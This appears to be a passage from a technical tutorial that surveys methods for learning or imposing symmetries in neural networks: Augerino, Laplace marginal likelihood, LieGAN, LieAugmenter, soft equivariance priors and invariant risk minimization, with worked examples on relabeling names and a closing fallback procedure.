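On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy with four copies of each image, compared with 92.6% for standard augmentation. With one copy, it reached 92.2%, so averaging over copies may explain the gain.

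The regularizer favors the widest symmetry consistent with the training data. With the alphabetical pairs, it would favor both relabeling and reversal until together they gave two different answers for BA. The data doesn't determine which of the two to drop.

Benton and colleagues report that the value of the regularization weight λ hardly matters. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues found that it did matter on digits with a limited range of rotations (*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, 2022). Augerino also failed when they replaced the range parameter with its inverse, because the regularizer assumes that a larger number means more invariance. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out that Augerino is also limited by using the same range for every input, although a 0 can be rotated further than a 6 and still be recognized.

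### Weighing symmetry against fit

Immer and colleagues choose the symmetry by its marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the whole training set when averaged over all the weights it might have had:

p(D | η) = ∫ p(D | w, η) p(w | η) dw.

Here D is the training data and η describes the symmetry. A symmetric model can represent fewer functions, so it gives each one a higher probability. It scores well if the data fits one of them and badly otherwise.

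The calculation for the alphabetical pairs assumes that the answer is always one of the two letters in the string and that each model starts by treating both as equally likely. Without a symmetry, the six answers are independent coin tosses, so their joint probability is 1/64. Under the 24 relabelings, all six strings share one orbit, so a single toss determines every answer and the probability is 1/2. Under reversal, the six strings lie in six different orbits, so the probability is again 1/64.

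Relabeling scores 32 times higher than reversal. The ratio would be the same even if the person who wrote the examples had alphabetical order in mind, because the examples would be identical. Relabelings of the whole alphabet also score 1/2, since no training string contains an E. The marginal likelihood therefore can't show whether the symmetry extends to letters outside the data.

For a neural network, nobody can compute the integral exactly. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which examines the loss near the trained weights w*:

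log p(D | η) ≈ log p(D | w*, η) + log p(w*) − ½ log |H/2π|.

The first term measures fit, and the second measures how plausible the weights were before seeing the data. H describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move, so the last term penalizes solutions that depend on finely tuned weights. A valid symmetry can improve the total without improving the fit. The program can then adjust η by gradient steps during training, without separate validation data.

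With a large image network on CIFAR-10, this method reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for Augerino and 85.2% without learned invariance. The method is slower than Augerino, and Immer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the approximation is hard to verify. It also sometimes chose the wrong symmetry, learning invariance to shifts instead of size on images they had enlarged or shrunk. They suspect this happened because the method sampled horizontal and vertical scaling independently, while the images had changed equally in both directions.

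### Searching for generators

Augerino and the method of Immer and colleagues start from a list of transformations. Other methods search for the transformations themselves, using the fact that many small steps can build up a continuous group. A matrix called a generator describes the direction of the step. For rotations of the plane, the generator is

L = [0 −1; 1 0],

and the matrix exponential exp(wL) rotates by the angle w.

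Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, learn L with two competing components. One transforms real examples, and the other, a discriminator D, tries to tell the transformed examples from the originals. Their method, LieGAN, optimizes

min over L, max over D: E[log D(x, y) + log(1 − D(gx, gy))], with g = exp(Σ w_i L_i).

If a generator left its input unchanged, the discriminator could not distinguish the output from real data, so one penalty discourages transformations that barely change the input. Another keeps the generators different from one another.

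On simulated two-body orbits, LieGAN recovered the rotation generator almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. On particle-physics data, where the true group has six generators, Yang and colleagues set LieGAN to look for seven. It found the six and added one that rescales the inputs, so the generators it returns may not all be symmetries.

LieGAN's main weakness is that it looks for transformations that keep the data distribution the same. If the training digits are all within 90 degrees of upright, a larger turn produces upside-down digits that the discriminator can easily tell from the real data, even though their labels are still right. For rotations, the theorem that guarantees a perfect match assumes that the data is spread evenly over each orbit.

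Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025), in *LieAugmenter*, replace the discriminator with the prediction task. They train a network Ψ and the generators together on

α · E‖y − Ψ(x)‖² + β · E‖Ψ(gx) − gy‖₁ + penalties,

where α and β are weights. A transformation that changes the right answer in a different way raises the second term. The penalties again discourage trivial and duplicate generators, and they also favor generators with few nonzero entries. They are necessary because, as the paper proves, every subgroup of the true group also brings the second term to zero when the predictions are right.

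When the training digits were within 90 degrees of upright and the test digits were not, accuracy was 55.2% without augmentation, 90.8% with LieAugmenter, 91.6% with augmentation based on LieGAN, and 99.1% with augmentation using the known rotations. LieAugmenter was thus 8.3 points less accurate than augmentation with the known rotations, although Santos-Escriche and colleagues write that the two match. Its accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

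### What the search methods can do for names

These methods are poorly suited to renaming. If each symbol has its own input unit, swapping two symbols is a reflection, and no continuous path of invertible linear transformations connects the identity to a reflection. Cycling three symbols is a rotation, so a path exists, but the intermediate transformations turn a symbol such as A into a blend of symbols, which is not a valid input.

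| Method | What the engineer must supply | Can it find relabelings? |
|---|---|---|
| Augerino | A list of smoothly adjustable transformations | No |
| Marginal likelihood | Candidate symmetries and a prior over weights | It can compare candidates, but the gradient version needs adjustable transformations |
| LieGAN | How matrices act on inputs and answers, and a maximum number of generators | Not swaps; it found sevenths of a turn when restricted to whole-number steps |
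| LieAugmenter | The same, plus the weights of the loss terms | Not swaps |

According to Yang and colleagues, a 2020 method by Zhou and colleagues can learn finite groups, but its memory use grows in proportion to the group's size. This makes it impractical for the 4 × 10²⁶ relabelings of a 26-letter alphabet. For names, an engineer will usually do better by proposing a few ways to divide the vocabulary into interchangeable and fixed tokens and comparing them.

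### Constraints that data can overrule

An engineer who is fairly confident in a symmetry can make departures from it costly instead of impossible. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, write each layer's weights as W = A + B, where A is equivariant and B is unrestricted. Training minimizes

task loss + ‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²).

In their experiments with simulated physical systems, σ_a² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1, so departures from the symmetry were penalized far more than equivariant weights of the same size. Suppose one name in a three-name layer needs a weight 0.5 above the value it shares with the others. Putting that 0.5 in B adds a penalty of 0.125, regardless of the amount of data. The total loss from ignoring the exception grows with every example it affects, so with enough examples it will exceed the penalty, and training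 will favor learning the exception.

These networks did nearly as well as strictly equivariant ones when the symmetry was exact, about as well as ordinary networks when it was wrong, and better than both when it was approximate. On CIFAR-10, a soft preference for shift symmetry gave an error of 12.6%, compared with 12.0% for a convolutional network and 37.6% for an unconstrained one. When the networks had to predict the motion of simulated robots, the soft constraint helped with two robots but raised the error after 100 steps from 16% to 20% for a third.

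When the symmetry is exact, the free part B adds parameters and computation with no benefit. It also removes the guarantee of equivariance, and Wang found that a softly equivariant network never became as exactly equivariant as a strict one. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes newer methods that shrink the free part to zero during training, which restores exact symmetry, but training still takes more computation.

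A strict constraint can also help when the symmetry is only approximate. Wang broke the rotational symmetry of a simulated world and tested networks in unfamiliar orientations. The strictly constrained network's error rose, but it stayed below the unconstrained network's even after more than half of the symmetry was gone.

For relabeling, the greater danger is that a model trained with a soft constraint can break the symmetry to use a spurious cue. If a name happens to predict the answer in the training data, using it lowers the loss just as learning a genuine exception to the symmetry would. A soft constraint therefore discourages reliance on surface cues only while they are weak or rare.

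### When ordinary networks extend a symmetry

A network might not need to be told the symmetry if it could learn it from some classes and apply it to others. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) tested this with handwritten digits. The training set included nine digits at each of several evenly spaced angles, but the tenth was never upright. The networks then had to classify upright examples of the tenth digit.

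With eight rotation angles, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes didn't help. With many more angles they succeeded, but accuracy rose gradually, without a sudden jump that would have suggested the networks had learned rotation as a rule.

Perin and Deny explain the failure with kernel regression, which very wide networks approximate. Take two classes, labeled +1 and −1, whose images alternate around a circle, and leave one image out. Let K be the matrix of similarities between all the images, and y the list of labels. A standard formula for the error at left-out point i is the size of

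(K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii.

Because of the circular arrangement, K splits into frequencies with strengths λ. The alternating labels are exactly the highest frequency, so K⁻¹y = y/λ_N, where λ_N is the strength of that frequency. The bottom of the fraction is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. The error is therefore

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

If ε is below 1, the prediction has the right sign.

With two images per class and a similarity of 0.4 between images of the same class, the error is 2.29 and the prediction is wrong when neighboring images from different classes have a similarity of 0.6. Lowering that similarity to 0.2 reduces the error to 0.82 and makes the prediction right, even though the symmetry is the same and only the distance between the classes has changed. Including more angles in each orbit also reduces the error, because the missing image then has closer neighbors of its own class.

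Invariance carried over when nearby images were enough to give the answer. The kernel did not learn that rotation preserves labels, even though its training data included the other class at every angle. The exception is an architecture already invariant to the transformation, such as a convolutional network that averages over all positions, which had zero error on shifted digits.

The theory assumes a fixed similarity measure, and applying it to real digits requires smoothing the similarity matrix until it has the circular form. Its predictions still tracked the results of ordinary trained networks. Perin and Deny accept that networks whose internal features change substantially during training might learn some symmetries. They cite a 2025 result by Jacot and colleagues in which such networks learned a different kind of symmetry, where the answer depends on only a few directions in the input.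 Tong and Pehlevan's results on sameness also suggest that it matters whether a network's features change.

If the same limits apply to names, a network that has seen some names in every role may still treat a rarely seen name differently. Redrawing names in every episode avoids relying on the network to generalize from common names to rare ones, because each name in the pool appears in every role.

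### Several environments instead of a group

In 2019, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which needs no group at all. The engineer sorts the training data into environments, such as different hospitals or newspapers, and the method looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them. The practical version minimizes

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(s·f)/ds at s = 1)²],

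where R_e is the average loss in environment e and s rescales the network's outputs. The penalty is zero when no environment would benefit from more or less confident predictions.

The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses colored digits. The shape of the digit matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. The right level of confidence in color therefore differs between the two training environments, while 75% confidence in shape is right in both. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test, and the paper's method reached 66.9%.

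The method can't remove a cue that is equally reliable in every environment, such as a coin that is always at the end of the level. There are other failures too:

- Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that a linear model may need more environments than there are independent directions in which the unstable features vary. With nonlinear models, a network can almost satisfy the penalty and still rely on those features in a new environment.
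- Kamath and colleagues found in 2021 that the practical penalty can miss the intended invariance in simple variants of the colored-digit task, even with unlimited data, and do worse than ordinary training.
- In a careful comparison across several image datasets in 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method for learning from multiple environments beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

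Randomly relabeling each episode in effect creates a new environment, so an engineer who can rename safely has far more environments than anyone could collect. Invariant risk minimization is more useful when the suspected cue varies between data sources but no program can edit it.

### A fallback procedure

1. Write down several candidate groups, including small ones, and look for inputs on which they disagree, like BA. Ask someone who knows the task for the right answers. A few such labels can settle what a large training set leaves open. If only part of a group seems right, *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) describes penalties that can identify which subgroup holds.

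2. Train one model for each remaining candidate and one without any symmetry, then test them on transformations kept out of training. The test answers must come from real examples or from people. If a program transforms the old answers according to a candidate, that candidate has written its own answer key.

3. Repeat any automatic search with different random starting weights. On data without a continuous symmetry, LieAugmenter put almost all the weight of its generator on one entry, and that entry changed from run to run. A symmetry that appears in only one run is probably not real.

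4. If one candidate does best in all the tests, impose it through augmentation or the architecture. If the tests conflict, for example because renaming helps with people but hurts with places, use a soft constraint. Unlike a strict constraint, it sets no error floor if the symmetry turns out to be wrong.

5. Measure how much the unrestricted part of the network contributes. Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation*, attach a deliberately restricted free path to a strictly equivariant network and observe whether its contribution dies out. If it survives, test the model on held-out symbols with and without the free path. If the path helps only on familiar names, it has probably learned a surface cue, and the engineer should tighten the constraint.
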